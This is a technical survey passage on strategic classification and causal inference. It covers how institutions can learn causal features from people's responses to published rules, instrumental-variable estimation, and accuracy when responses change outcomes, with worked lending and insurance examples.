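Miller and colleagues prove that, under their theorem's conditions, a general solver would reveal the direction of every edge. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) stays close to this result when it says that designing a model for improvement requires solving "a non-trivial causal inference problem". Góis and colleagues write that incentivising improvement requires learning causal features. That is too strong for a single rule, which may work by luck and may not even use a causal feature, as when rewarding coding-test scores led people to practise.

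Podimata goes further, writing that designing good rules is equivalent to identifying the causal model. The theorem gives only one direction of this equivalence, and only for the arrows. Knowing all the arrows, and even the results of every possible experiment, may not be enough to solve the good incentives problem. Peters and colleagues describe two models that have the same arrows and experimental results but different counterfactuals. Suppose three variables have the values 1, 0 and 0. If the first had been 0, the third would still have been 0 in one model, but 2 in the other. Now suppose the third variable is the outcome, the features include a record of it, and costs allow only people with these values to move, and only by changing the first variable to 0. Then some rule raises the average outcome in the second model, but no rule does in the first.

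An institution that regularly produces improvement plausibly must have causal knowledge from somewhere, but this has not been proved. Miller and colleagues conclude similarly that attempts without causal reasoning are "unlikely to succeed". The theorem gives no probability that a guess will work, and the borrowing example shows how a guess can fail but not how often. Miller and colleagues cite several incentive schemes that failed in practice, but supporting the claim would also require knowing how often schemes succeed when their designers do not know what causes the outcome.

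The title goes too far if it means that all work on strategic classification involves causal discovery. Hardt and colleagues aim for accuracy and treat outcomes as fixed. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies fixed outcomes as one of the field's key assumptions and relaxes it with a graph that includes causal, non-causal and unobserved variables. The standard model is then the special case with no causal features, which is a strong causal assumption but involves no discovery. The theorem adds little here, because I(f) is zero for every rule and a solver would always report failure.

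Even the work on improvement mostly assumes causal knowledge instead of discovering it, so "causal assumptions in disguise" would describe it better than "causal modelling in disguise". In the conference version of their paper, Miller and colleagues write that earlier researchers, including Kleinberg and Raghavan, and Haghtalab and colleagues, sidestepped the difficulty.

The same description fits the model by Shrivastava and colleagues. They assume that the past relationship between features and outcomes still holds when people respond, and that a higher value of any feature never lowers the chance of a good outcome. Agents in their model only raise their features, so no response can make anyone less qualified. Finding a rule that produces improvement is then easy, because they have assumed the answer to the causal question.

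Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, object to the causal framework. They point out that people often cannot change a recorded feature directly. A student can get a higher exam score by studying or by hiring an imposter, so they argue that it is "sometimes meaningless" to ask whether the score is a causal feature. This is a fair objection to the proof, in which agents set a feature to whatever value they like. But the college still needs to know how studying and cheating each affect a student's ability, and that is a causal question. Xie and colleagues answer it by assuming that cheating never makes a student qualified, while studying does so with a fixed probability.

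## Learning which features are causal from agents' responses

A lender may be unable to tell from past records whether raising credit scores makes applicants more reliable, but it can find out by publishing a rule and measuring how reliable applicants are afterwards. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose the lender rewards higher scores and every applicant raises theirs by 1. Average reliability rises from 0 to 0.8 if the score causes reliability, and stays at 0 if reliability causes the score. With 100 applicants, the average has a standard error of 0.1, so one trial would almost certainly distinguish the two cases.

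The rule works as an indirect intervention. The lender controls the rule, but applicants decide which features to change.

### Three aims that can call for different rules

Shavit and colleagues study such trials in a linear model. The institution gives each person a score instead of a yes-or-no decision, as when an insurer sets premiums. It may not see all of a person's features x. People choose a list of efforts a, and a matrix M converts effort into features, so one kind of effort can change several features at once:

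x′ = x + Ma.

Effort a costs ½‖a‖², and the person receives the score θ · x′, where θ gives hidden features zero weight. The best response is a = Mᵀθ, so everyone who responds changes their features by MMᵀθ. The outcome is β · x′ plus noise, where β lists the true effect of each feature. If everyone responds, the average outcome changes by β · MMᵀθ.

An institution may want to raise the average outcome, to predict outcomes accurately after people respond, or to learn β. An example adapted from Shavit and colleagues shows how these aims can conflict. A car insurer can see car ownership, minivan driving and motorcycle licences, but not how carefully people drive. A unit of the licence feature and a unit of careful driving each add 1 to a driver's safety, while car ownership and minivan driving have no effect.

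Drivers can make two kinds of effort. A unit of effort spent on buying a new car adds 1 to car ownership and 2 to careful driving, because people want to protect the car. A unit spent on learning to ride a motorcycle adds 1 to the licence feature but subtracts 2 from careful driving, because riding makes people more reckless. Minivan drivers tend to be careful already, because many are parents.

The table assumes that every feature has a variance of 1 and that only minivan driving and careful driving are correlated, with a correlation of 0.5. Everyone responds, and the insurer adds a constant to make its predictions right on average. The prediction errors exclude noise in the outcome.

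| Aim | Weights on car, minivan and licence | Change in average safety | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise safety | 0.89, 0, −0.45 | +2.24 | 3.89 |
| Predict safety | 0, 0.5, 1 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Recover the true effects | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the squares of the weights add up to 1. Shavit and colleagues impose this limit because without it, larger weights would always produce more improvement. The rule that makes drivers safest penalises the licence because, although the licence itself makes people safer, the effort of getting one does more harm than good.

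Shavit and colleagues write that if the institution can see every feature, the true effects are the best weights for all three aims. That is right for prediction, but other weights can raise outcomes more when some features are easier to change than others. Suppose two visible features each add 1 to the outcome, and a unit of effort adds 1 to the first feature or 2 to the second. Equal weights raise the average outcome by 3.54, while weights of 0.24 on the first and 0.97 on the second raise it by 4.12.

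### Testing one feature at a time

The algorithm for raising outcomes is simple.

1. Publish a rule with all weights at zero, and record the average outcome.
2. For each visible feature, publish a rule that rewards only that feature, and record how much the average outcome changes.
3. Use these changes as the weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

In the example, the insurer would see safety change by +2 for car ownership, 0 for minivans and −1 for licences, which gives the weights in the first row of the table. The insurer could run all the trials at the same time on different groups of drivers.

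This approach avoids the obstacle in Miller and colleagues' theorem, which concerns institutions that have only past data. An institution may also need little causal knowledge. The insurer can choose the best linear rule by learning what happens when it rewards each feature, without ever learning that careful driving matters or that owning a car has no effect in itself.

Prediction is harder if only some people respond, because no single constant corrects the predictions for both those who respond and those who don't. People's responses also depend on the rule's weights, so the prediction error is a fourth-degree function of the weights and may have several low points. Shavit and colleagues search for the lowest by deploying one candidate rule after another. If a rule overestimates the average outcome, they use its actual error. If it underestimates the average outcome, they use the error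 it would have had if nobody had responded. This removes the misleading low points if the best rule for the original data overestimates the effect of people's responses.

The algorithm for learning β works only if the institution can see every feature that affects the outcome. The institution first observes people without a rule, then rewards each feature in turn to learn how people respond. From these responses, it calculates which rule would make the features' effects easiest to separate, deploys that rule, and fits an ordinary regression to the new data. If the outcome also includes an unknown constant, data from this one rule may not be enough, because everyone's features shift by the same amount and the regression may not separate the effect of that shift from the constant. Including the data collected without a rule would solve this.

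Rewarding features one at a time can also reveal the whole causal graph. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, give an algorithm that needs only one round per variable for a class of costs that includes quadratic ones. They assume that the institution already knows the graph's skeleton and that there are no hidden common causes. People in their model already know the full graph, which the institution is trying to learn, and take it into account when they respond.

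### Retraining as an experiment

A bank may not want to base its lending on one feature alone. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that periodic retraining can instead reveal the causal features. The institution deploys a linear rule, waits for a batch of people to respond, refits the rule to all the data so far, and repeats.

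In one example, high school grades help students succeed at university, while the make of car their parents drive to the visit day is only correlated with success. Suppose that, for each past applicant, both features and success had the same value z. A model that gives each feature a weight of 0.5 then fits the past data perfectly. Each new applicant can spend 1 on improving their features, and a one-unit improvement costs 2 for grades and 1 for the car. They all choose the car, because spending the 1 there raises their score twice as much.

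The new applicants therefore have grades of z, cars of z + 1 and success of z. When the university refits its rule, only weights of 1 for grades and 0 for the car fit all the data, so the applicants' gaming has led it to stop rewarding the car. The next applicants spend their effort on grades, which raises both their grades and their success by 0.5.

Retraining can also get stuck. In another of their examples, everyone starts with zero on two features, the true effects are 1 and 2, and both features cost the same to change. If the initial rule gives more weight to the feature with the smaller effect, everyone raises that feature by 1 and gets an outcome of 1. A weight of 1 on that feature then fits the data, whatever the weight on the other. A common convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which here are 1 and 0. People therefore keep changing the same feature, and the institution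 never discovers that the other has twice the effect.

Bechavod and colleagues solve this by adding a large weight in directions that the data do not yet cover. In the example, the institution might choose weights of 1 and 5. People would then raise the neglected feature by 1, and the institution would learn that its effect is 2. With this method, people change every feature within as many batches as there are features, and the estimates approach the true effects as the batches grow.

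This fix makes retraining more like the deliberate tests that retraining was meant to avoid. The data don't support a weight of 5, and using it would lead the institution to predict an outcome of 5 for people who achieve 2.

The method also requires people to make real changes. If applicants reported better grades without earning them, even grades would seem to have no effect on success. It assumes, too, that noise in the outcome averages zero whatever a person's features are, which rules out hidden common causes of the features and the outcome.

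### The published rule as an instrument

Hidden common causes are likely in many of these settings. A student's family background may affect both test scores and success at university. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, deal with this by using the rule as an instrument, a variable that helps to isolate the effect of a cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard conditions for a valid instrument:

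- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to the hidden common causes.
- Relevance: the instrument changes the feature whose effect is in question.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through that feature.

Suppose each unit of savings raises a borrower's reliability by 0.5. An advantaged background adds 4 to savings, and separately adds 4 to reliability. The lender can't see backgrounds. For each applicant, it randomly chooses a weight θ of 0 or 2 to give to savings, and tells the applicant which it chose. The applicant responds by raising their savings by θ.

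| Background | Weight θ | Savings after responding | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Advantaged | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Disadvantaged | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Advantaged | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The instrument gives the true effect of savings on reliability. If the four groups are equally large, an ordinary regression gives 1.3, more than twice as much, because it also picks up the effect of background.

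1. Estimate how the weight affects savings. Average savings rise from 4 to 6 when θ rises by 2, so the effect is 1 per unit of weight.
2. Estimate how the weight affects reliability. Average reliability rises from 4 to 5, so the effect is 0.5 per unit.
3. Divide the effect on reliability by the effect on savings: 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

Statisticians call this two-stage least squares. With several features, the effect of the weights on the features is a matrix, and the institution multiplies by its inverse instead of dividing. The institution therefore has to vary the weights independently, and people have to be able to change every feature. An institution that only wants to raise outcomes can stop at step 2, which estimates the same quantities as Shavit and colleagues' one-feature tests.

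Harris and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on the records of 1,000 students. They assumed that scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, had no effect on university grades, but that background affected both. The results of ordinary regression incorrectly suggested that 100 extra SAT points raised the university grade average by about 0.05 points, while the instrumental estimate approached zero. However, the simulation varied the rule very widely. More than a third of the applicants faced a rule that penalised higher SAT scores, and no real university would use such a rule.

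### When the conditions fail

Harris and colleagues treat relevance and exclusion as true by design, and ensure independence by choosing the weights without regard to applicants' backgrounds. Independence is less certain if an institution relies on past changes to its rule. For example, a lender may have tightened its rule during a recession, when borrowers were more likely to default anyway. Exclusion fails if the rule also sets the interest rate, since a higher rate can itself cause default.

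Exclusion also fails if people change hidden features in response to the rule. In the car insurance example, the instrumental method would estimate the effect of car ownership as 2 and that of a licence as −1, but the true effects are 0 and 1. The estimates correctly describe what happens when the insurer rewards each feature, but not the effect of the feature itself. Harris and colleagues show that no method can recover the true effects in general if people can change hidden features. For example, if a hidden feature always equals a visible one, the outcomes are the same whether each has an effect of 1 or one has an effect of 2 and the other has none.

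A lender faces a further problem because it sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. Suppose it accepts those with savings of at least 4. With a weight of 0, only advantaged applicants get loans, and their average reliability is 7. With a weight of 2, both groups get loans, and average reliability is 5. Average savings among accepted applicants are 6 in both cases, so the reward appears to reduce reliability without changing savings. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, give conditions under which a single institution can correct this bias. If several institutions compete, applicants respond to all their rules at once, and the institutions must follow a common protocol to recover the true effects.

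Linear models can also mislead. Suppose savings above 8 added nothing to reliability. The figures in the table and the estimate of 0.5 would be the same, but a weight of 4 would raise advantaged applicants' savings from 6 to 10 and their reliability by 1, rather than the 2 the lender expected.

### The cost of informative experiments

Much of the harm from these experiments falls on the people being assessed. When the car insurer tests a reward for motorcycle licences, average safety falls by 1, which means more accidents. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that their methods make an institution's decisions substantially less accurate while it is learning. They recommend the methods mainly where outcomes appear quickly, as with short-term creditworthiness, because the institution must wait for outcomes after each new rule. They also assume that new people arrive in every round, because someone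 who bought a car in response to one rule would still own it under the next.

Harris and colleagues note that people may see randomly chosen rules as unfair, and suggest that institutions limit the variation to what is acceptable. Smaller variation gives less information. With one feature and n applicants, the standard error of the instrumental estimate is roughly

sd(u) / (k · sd(θ) · √n),

where sd means standard deviation, u is the part of the outcome that the feature doesn't explain, and k is how much people change the feature per unit of weight. In the savings example, sd(u) is 2 and the other two quantities are 1, so 400 applicants give a standard error of 0.1. If the lender used weights of 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 2, it would treat applicants more equally but need 1,600 of them for the same precision.

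Real responses may be too small or too variable to learn from. In the Kenyan experiment, the estimated increase in calls under the disclosed income rule was barely larger than its standard error. A common rule of thumb is that an instrument's effect on the feature should be at least three standard errors, because the causal estimate is calculated by dividing by that effect and is unreliable if the effect could easily be zero.

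### Errors in how people perceive the rule

All these models assume that people who respond know the rule, though Shavit and colleagues let some people ignore it. Podimata writes that researchers have no standard model of partial information to replace this assumption. Harris and colleagues warn that institutions should check whether people know the rule and respond rationally before relying on the estimates.

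Their estimate can remain accurate despite considerable misperception, because it uses the features people end up with instead of calculating them from the rule. Suppose applicants in the savings example perceive the weight with a random error η, as in the noisy response model, and so raise their savings by θ + η. The two groups' average savings still differ by 2 and their average reliability by 1, so the estimate is still 0.5.

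In large samples, this error doesn't make the estimate less precise. An applicant who saves one unit too much also becomes 0.5 more reliable, so the extra variation cancels out in the division. Shavit and colleagues' one-feature tests measure only the outcome, so the extra variation remains. Random misperception still leaves the average right but makes it noisier, and the institution needs more people to get the same precision.

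Random errors in how people perceive the weights can help retraining. In the example where retraining got stuck, the weights were 1 and 0, and everyone changed the same feature. If people perceived each weight with an independent normal error of standard deviation 0.5, about one in seven would change the neglected feature instead. The institution would discover that feature's effect without deliberately giving it a large weight.

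People who ignore the rule make the instrumental estimate less precise. If half the applicants never read it, the differences in average savings and reliability both halve. The estimate is still 0.5, but its standard error doubles, so the lender needs four times as many applicants to get the same precision. If everyone overlooks the weight on a feature, the lender learns nothing about that feature.

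Systematic misreading doesn't bias the instrumental estimate either, as long as the feature has the same effect on everyone. If effects differ, the estimate reflects the effect on the people who respond. Suppose half the applicants understand the rule and would gain 0.2 in reliability per unit of savings, while the other half don't notice it and would gain 0.8. The estimate would be 0.2, although the average effect is 0.5.

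Misperception causes bias if it changes something that the institution can't see. An applicant who wrongly concludes that they can't get a loan may stop saving and also become careless about paying bills. If the lender records only savings, it will attribute the whole fall in reliability to the fall in savings. Assigning the weights at random does not prevent this, because the rule now affects the outcome through bill-paying as well as savings.

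## Accuracy after adaptation when features change the outcome

A lender may not care whether its rule makes applicants more reliable, as long as it accepts the people who will repay and rejects the rest. Miller and colleagues' theorem is about improving outcomes, so it doesn't cover this lender. But if responding to the rule changes whether applicants repay, the lender's predictions can still go wrong. Horowitz and Rosenfeld study only accuracy in *Causal Strategic Classification*, and they argue that earlier causal work conflated the fact that outcomes can change with the goal of improving them.

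Accurate classification and better outcomes can conflict. Suppose a rule leads ten unqualified applicants to raise their scores enough to get loans, but only five become good borrowers. Average outcomes rise, but the lender makes five bad loans. If the rule were so strict that none of the ten tried to meet it, the lender would correctly reject them all, but none of them would become better borrowers.

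### Two kinds of shift

Responses always change how many people have each set of features. They may also change what those features say about the outcome.

In the lending example, if raising a score has no effect on repayment, the applicants who raise theirs to the cutoff of 60 default, and the repayment rate at that score no longer matches the old records. If raising a score does produce repayment, more people have a score of 60, but they repay at the same rate as before. Statisticians call this second case covariate shift, and it is easier to handle because predictions based on the old records are still correct for each score.

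Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that a rule using only causal features produces covariate shift if the unseen causes of the outcome are independent of those features. The condition fails if, for example, people with high incomes tend to have wealthy parents who help with repayments. Someone who raises their income doesn't gain that help, so they will repay less often than people in the old records with the same income.

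Leaving out the other features has a price, because they can carry information about the unseen causes. The institution therefore looks for the rule f that minimises

Pr( f(x′) ≠ h*(x′_c, u) ).

Here x′_c is the causal part of the features after the response, u is the unseen causes, and h* gives the true outcome that x′_c and u together produce.

### Learning the effects along with the rule

The institution knows neither h* nor u. The method in *Causal Strategic Classification* estimates what it needs in four steps.

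1. Fit a model of the outcome to the old records, using the causal features and the merely correlated ones. The correlated features stand in for u.
2. For each candidate rule, work out how people would respond. Predict their new outcomes from their new causal features and their original correlated features, since changing a correlated feature doesn't change u. Choose the rule with the fewest predicted errors.
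3. Deploy the rule and collect new data. These contain people's altered correlated features, so estimate the original values from the old records and refit the outcome model.
4. Repeat, and in early rounds favour rules that lead people towards features that are rare in the data, where the outcome model is least certain.

The method needs the cost function and a list of which features are causal. It then learns how large their effects are. These estimates can be wrong in the first round if the correlated features are a poor substitute for u and u is related to the causal features, because the estimated effects of the causal features will then include some of the effect of u.

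Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested the method on real features from credit card and spam data, with simulated responses and an outcome function they built themselves. Welfare in the table is users' average payoff after costs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam | Welfare, card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% | 0.25 |
| Expects responses, treats outcomes as fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% | −0.16 |
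| Expects responses and changed outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% | −0.48 |
| The same, with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% | −0.65 |

On the fraud data, the causal method gained accuracy by getting more people to change their features, many of them in ways that produced good outcomes. With exploration, the share of people with good outcomes rose by 12 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for the method that treated outcomes as fixed. Users were still worse off on average, because the welfare measure includes the cost of changing features but not the benefit of better outcomes.

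On the spam data, the gain came from avoiding harm. Increasing one causal feature improved outcomes up to a point and then worsened them, but most of the old records fell below that point. The fixed-outcome method rewarded increases in this feature and turned 7 per cent of users from good to bad. Its estimated accuracy was 91 per cent, but its true accuracy was 84 per cent.

Accuracy fell slowly as the researchers mislabelled more features as causal or non-causal, and even with every label wrong it was no lower than under the fixed-outcome method. Dropping the mislabelled features reduced accuracy more than using them under the wrong label.

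### A strict cutoff that creates good borrowers

An institution can use the effect of features on outcomes to remove errors that no rule could avoid if people didn't change their features. Suppose applicants can raise their scores only by paying down debt, and two applicants start at every whole score from 0 to 100. One has a steady job and repays if their score is at least 60, and the other has irregular work and repays only if it is at least 70. The lender can't see who has which job, so it can't tell which applicants with scores from 60 to 69 would repay. As before, applicants will raise their scores by up to ten points.

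| Cutoff | Errors if nobody responds | Errors if a higher score produces repayment | Errors if it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 bad loans | 20 bad loans | 30 bad loans |
| 70 | 10 good borrowers rejected | 0 | 10 bad loans |
| 80 | 30 good borrowers rejected | 10 good borrowers rejected | 10 good borrowers rejected |

With a cutoff of 70, every applicant who scores from 60 to 69 raises their score to 70, and at 70 they all repay. Without this change, the cutoff would seem too strict for applicants with steady jobs. With it, ten people who would have defaulted repay, and the lender no longer needs to know about applicants' jobs.

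If the score has no effect on repayment, the same 20 people raise their scores to 70 at the same cost, but nobody's outcome changes. The ten with steady jobs incur a total cost of 5.5 to get loans they would have repaid anyway, and the other ten incur the same total cost and default.

Cutoffs of 60 and 70 both produce ten improvements, so improvement alone would not have led the lender to choose 70. At 60, ten applicants with steady jobs raise their scores from the fifties and become good borrowers, but that cutoff also admits 20 people who default.

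### The ambiguous region

Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their causal graph, the outcome has two causes, the causal features X_c and a hidden variable U. U also influences the spurious features X_s, which have no effect on the outcome. X_s predicts the outcome in past data because both depend on U.

They call a value of X_c ambiguous if the outcome could be good or bad depending on U. In the example above, the ambiguous region runs from 60 to 69. They prove (Theorem 4.6) that some rule using only X_c makes no errors once people respond, as long as everyone in the ambiguous region is willing to make the effort to leave it. The rule accepts only people whose outcome would be good whatever their U. People in the ambiguous region raise their X_c enough to be accepted, which makes their outcome good. People below the region either stay there, where the outcome is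 bad and the rule rejects them, or also raise their X_c enough to be accepted and get a good outcome.

The same rule stays accurate if people become willing to make larger changes to their features. If applicants in the lending example could raise their scores by 20 points, a cutoff of 70 would still produce no errors, whereas it would admit 30 defaulters if outcomes were fixed.

The theorem assumes that U and X_c fully determine the outcome, that raising the causal features never worsens the outcome, and that people who move know the rule and respond exactly. It also assumes that the ambiguous region is narrow enough for people to cross. If some applicants would default at any score, no cutoff can make them repay.

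An example from Góis and colleagues shows how a rule that uses X_s goes wrong. The causal feature can be called income and the spurious one education. Income is spread evenly from −1 to 1. Half the population has a hidden advantage and repays if income is at least −0.5, while the other half repays if income is at least 0. Education runs from 0 to 2 for people with the advantage and from −1 to 1 for the rest. Acceptance is worth 0.5, and changing either feature by one unit costs 1.

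| | Best linear rule if nobody responds | Income of at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after responding | 87% | 75% |
| Accepted but default | 16% | 0% |

The first rule requires an income of at least −0.14 − 0.22 × education. Nobody games it by changing their education, because income counts more than four times as much and is equally hard to change. The rule fails because it lets people with more education stop raising their income at a lower level, and some of them lack the hidden advantage that education normally signals.

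In this example, the theorem guarantees that the income rule makes no errors if people are willing to spend at least 0.5. Góis and colleagues show that it is still the best linear rule when people are willing to spend only a third, although at that level it rejects about 4 per cent of the population who would have repaid. Below a third, the best linear rule also uses education.

### When outcomes are partly random

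Their second main result, Theorem 5.2, does not assume that features and U determine the outcome. It concerns classifiers that predict a probability and that the institution trained before anyone responded. The measure of error is cross-entropy, which is especially high for confident mistakes. If the classifier predicts a 50 per cent chance of repayment, the error is 1 bit whether or not the borrower repays, but if it predicts 99 per cent and the borrower defaults, the error is 6.6 bits.

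Góis and colleagues split the loss after people respond into three parts: the randomness of the outcome itself, the information that the classifier lacks about U, and transfer error, which arises when the relationship it learned no longer holds. The best classifier that uses only X_c has no transfer error, and its loss is at most

H(U) + H(Y | X),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A classifier that also uses X_s knows more about U, but its transfer error can be arbitrarily large.

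The bound rules out very large losses but doesn't show that the causal classifier is accurate. If U has two possible values, the bound can be as high as 2 bits, while predicting 50 per cent for everyone never gives a loss above 1 bit.

The other classifiers' loss also depends on the institution's cutoff, and it grows without limit only as the cutoff approaches 100 per cent. Everyone who moves stops where their predicted probability of repaying equals the cutoff. If half of them then default, the classifier's average loss on them is 1 bit for a cutoff of 50 per cent, 1.7 bits for 90 per cent and 3.3 bits for 99 per cent.

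The absence of transfer error depends on U being unrelated to X_c, the same condition as for covariate shift. The paper's graph has no arrow between them, but in its illustration the hidden cause U is socioeconomic status and the causal feature X_c is income, and status plausibly affects income. Theorem 4.6 doesn't need U and X_c to be unrelated, because its rule accepts only people whose outcome is good for every value of U.

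### When applicants gain as well

A stricter rule usually makes people worse off if all they want is acceptance. Góis and colleagues prove this for institutions that switch from ignoring responses to anticipating them, under assumptions that include a flexible choice of rules. But someone who gets a mortgage and then defaults may lose the house. Their Proposition 6.8 gives the loss L from being accepted and then failing that would make people better off, on average, under the stricter rule:

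L > (ΔC + r · (P₁ + P₂)) / (P₃ + P₂).

ΔC is the increase in average spending, and r is the value of acceptance. P₁ is the share of people who would have succeeded under the old rule but now miss out. P₂ is the share who would have failed and now miss out, and P₃ is the share who would have failed and now succeed.

Suppose the lender in the example with two kinds of job raises its cutoff from 60 to 70, and a higher score causes repayment. Total spending stays at 11. Ten applicants with steady jobs, who would have raised their scores to 60 and repaid, now give up. Ten with irregular work no longer get loans on which they would have defaulted, and another ten raise their scores to 70 and repay. The condition becomes L > (10 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 1, so applicants gain overall only if a default costs them more than the loan is worth.

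The required loss can be smaller. In the income and education example, Góis and colleagues put it at just under 0.43 when acceptance is worth 0.5. Their calculation slightly understates what people spend under the first rule, and correcting this lowers the figure to about 0.39. These figures are averages, but people who lose a loan they would have repaid are worse off at any value of L.

### What the simulations leave out

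Góis and colleagues checked their results on simulated populations. As people became willing to put more effort into changing their features, the best linear rule put less weight on the spurious feature and finally ignored it. Rules that used the spurious feature also did badly when people put in more effort than the institution had planned for, while causal rules stayed accurate. But when the causal feature was much easier to change than the spurious one, few people gamed the rule, and a classifier trained on both features did slightly better than the causal one.

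Another set of simulations used features from a public credit-risk dataset, with income as the causal feature and age as the spurious one. The researchers generated the hidden variable and the repayments themselves, and let the simulated applicants change their age at a cost. All the simulations assume that the institution knows the costs and that everyone responds exactly to the rule. They confirm that the theory works in populations that meet its assumptions, but give no evidence of how many real populations meet them.

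The Kenyan phone experiment observed real responses, and a similar experiment could follow people for long enough to see whether their outcomes changed. Góis and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say they had no choice because nobody can observe true data from after people respond.

### Learning when every change is real

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how much data an institution needs if the outcome always follows the features. The standard model counts an error when the classifier's decision after adaptation, f(x′), differs from the true outcome for the original features, h(x). The paper's only change is to replace h(x) with h(x′), the true outcome for the new features.

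This small change makes perfect accuracy possible from limited data. In the lending example with a single standard of 60, any cutoff from 60 to 70 produces no errors, because everyone who reaches it repays and every good borrower can reach it. A lender can therefore overestimate the standard slightly without making mistakes. In ordinary learning, achieving an error rate of ε takes at least about 1/ε examples, and achieving zero error is usually impossible. Accuracy ignores effort, so a cutoff of 70 counts as perfect even though it imposes a social burden and improves nobody.

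However, accepting the wrong features is more dangerous when people can move towards them. Attias and colleagues give an example in which features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone between ¼ and ¾ qualifies except at one unknown point b. People inside that range can't move, and people outside it can move anywhere. In ordinary learning, a mistake about b wouldn't affect the error rate, since almost nobody is there. Here, if the rule accepts b, the whole unqualified half of the population may move to it. No algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 25 per cent.

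Institutions in this setting should therefore accept people only when they are confident that those people qualify. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) studies an extreme version, a rule that accepts only the exact features of people it has already seen succeed. With ordinary data this would reject almost everyone. But if people can move a fixed distance in any direction and the sample covers the successful population well enough, nearly everyone who qualifies can reach an accepted point. Letting people move farther can only reduce this rule's errors, whereas if changing features didn't change the outcome, it would give unqualified people more chances to copy qualified ones.

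Sharma and Sun also consider people who arrive one at a time, each able to move to at most Δ neighbouring sets of features. Their algorithm keeps a list of N candidate rules and accepts a set of features only if at least Δ/(Δ + 1) of the rules would. If one of the rules is perfect, the algorithm makes at most (Δ + 1) log N mistakes, while a simple majority vote can keep making mistakes forever.

Both papers assume that people's new features determine their outcomes in the same way as in the training data, though Sharma and Sun allow for random errors in the recorded outcomes. This rules out a hidden cause of the outcome that stays the same when the features change. Shrivastava and colleagues treat the outcome as probabilistic, but they also assume that its relationship to the features stays the same after people respond. In their tests on US census income data, allowing for improvement gave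 an error rate of 6.4 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for a method that treated outcomes as fixed. They simulated the outcomes after people responded, so the comparison shows how much the assumption helps when it holds but doesn't test how often that happens.

### When the best rule depends on the causal model

With one score, a lender may choose well without knowing whether the score affects repayment. If everyone at 60 or above would repay, a cutoff of 70 makes no errors either way. Shrivastava and colleagues prove a weaker result for settings where the chance of a good outcome rises with the features. Even if outcomes change, the best rule for fixed outcomes does at least as well as the best rule that ignores responses. With a single score, the best cutoff for changing outcomes lies between the cutoffs of those two rules. The guarantee fails if increasing a feature can make a good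 outcome less likely, as in the spam experiment.

With two features and a hidden cause, the lender's choice can depend on the causal model. In a variant of the income and education example, income might only be a sign of reliability, so that raising it would not affect repayment. The old records, the costs and people's responses would be the same whether or not raising income affects repayment. The lender could require an income of at least 0. It could also take the best linear rule for the old records, which uses education, and raise that rule's income requirement by 0.5 to offset people's responses.

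| Rule | Errors if raising income produces repayment | Errors if it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Income and education | 3.9% | 7.7% |

A lender that cares only about accuracy should ignore education in the first case and use it in the second, but it cannot tell from the old records which case it is in.

Trying a rule out would help, because a lender can count defaults without knowing what borrowers would have done otherwise. But it only learns whether the people it accepts repay. If raising income does produce repayment, the second rule's only errors are rejections of people who would have repaid. A lender using that rule would see no defaults and have no reason to suspect that a better rule existed.

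## How perception changes the causal effect of a rule

A rule that rewards higher income can raise repayment only if applicants think income counts. People decide which features to change based on the rule as they perceive it, and their outcomes depend on those changes. But the institution accepts or rejects them using the rule it actually deployed. People can therefore improve in response to a rule and still be rejected under it.

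### How a mistaken belief turns gaming into improvement

In the coding-test example from Miller and colleagues, practice (X) builds skill (Y), skill raises the test score (Z), and the rule rewards only Z. Suppose changing X by a₁ and Z by a₂ costs ½(a₁² + a₂²), so changing one feature doesn't affect the cost of changing the other. Agents who know the rule raise Z by 1 and leave X alone, so I(f) = 0. Miller and colleagues assume agents know the rule, so what follows extends their example and is not one of their results.

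Suppose agents believe that practice also counts, with weight p. They then maximise

pa₁ + a₂ − ½(a₁² + a₂²),

which leads them to raise X by p and Z by 1. Skill rises by p, although the deployed rule gives practice no weight.

| Deployed rule rewards | Agents believe it rewards | Change in X | Change in Z | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Z | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Z | Z, and X at half weight | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
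| Z | Z, with a half-weight penalty on X | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| X | X | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| X | Z | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The last row shows the reverse case, in which the institution rewards the causal feature but agents game the test because they believe that only the test counts.

More generally, let w be the perceived weights, θ the deployed weights, β the true effects of the features and C the cost matrix. Agents change their features by C⁻¹w, so the outcome changes by β · C⁻¹w and the score by θ · C⁻¹w. The deployed weights affect the outcome only through what agents believe about them. If agents' errors are random and average zero, as in the noisy response model, the average improvement is the same as if everyone knew the rule. The errors still waste effort, and with two features and the costs above, they raise each agent's average cost by σ².

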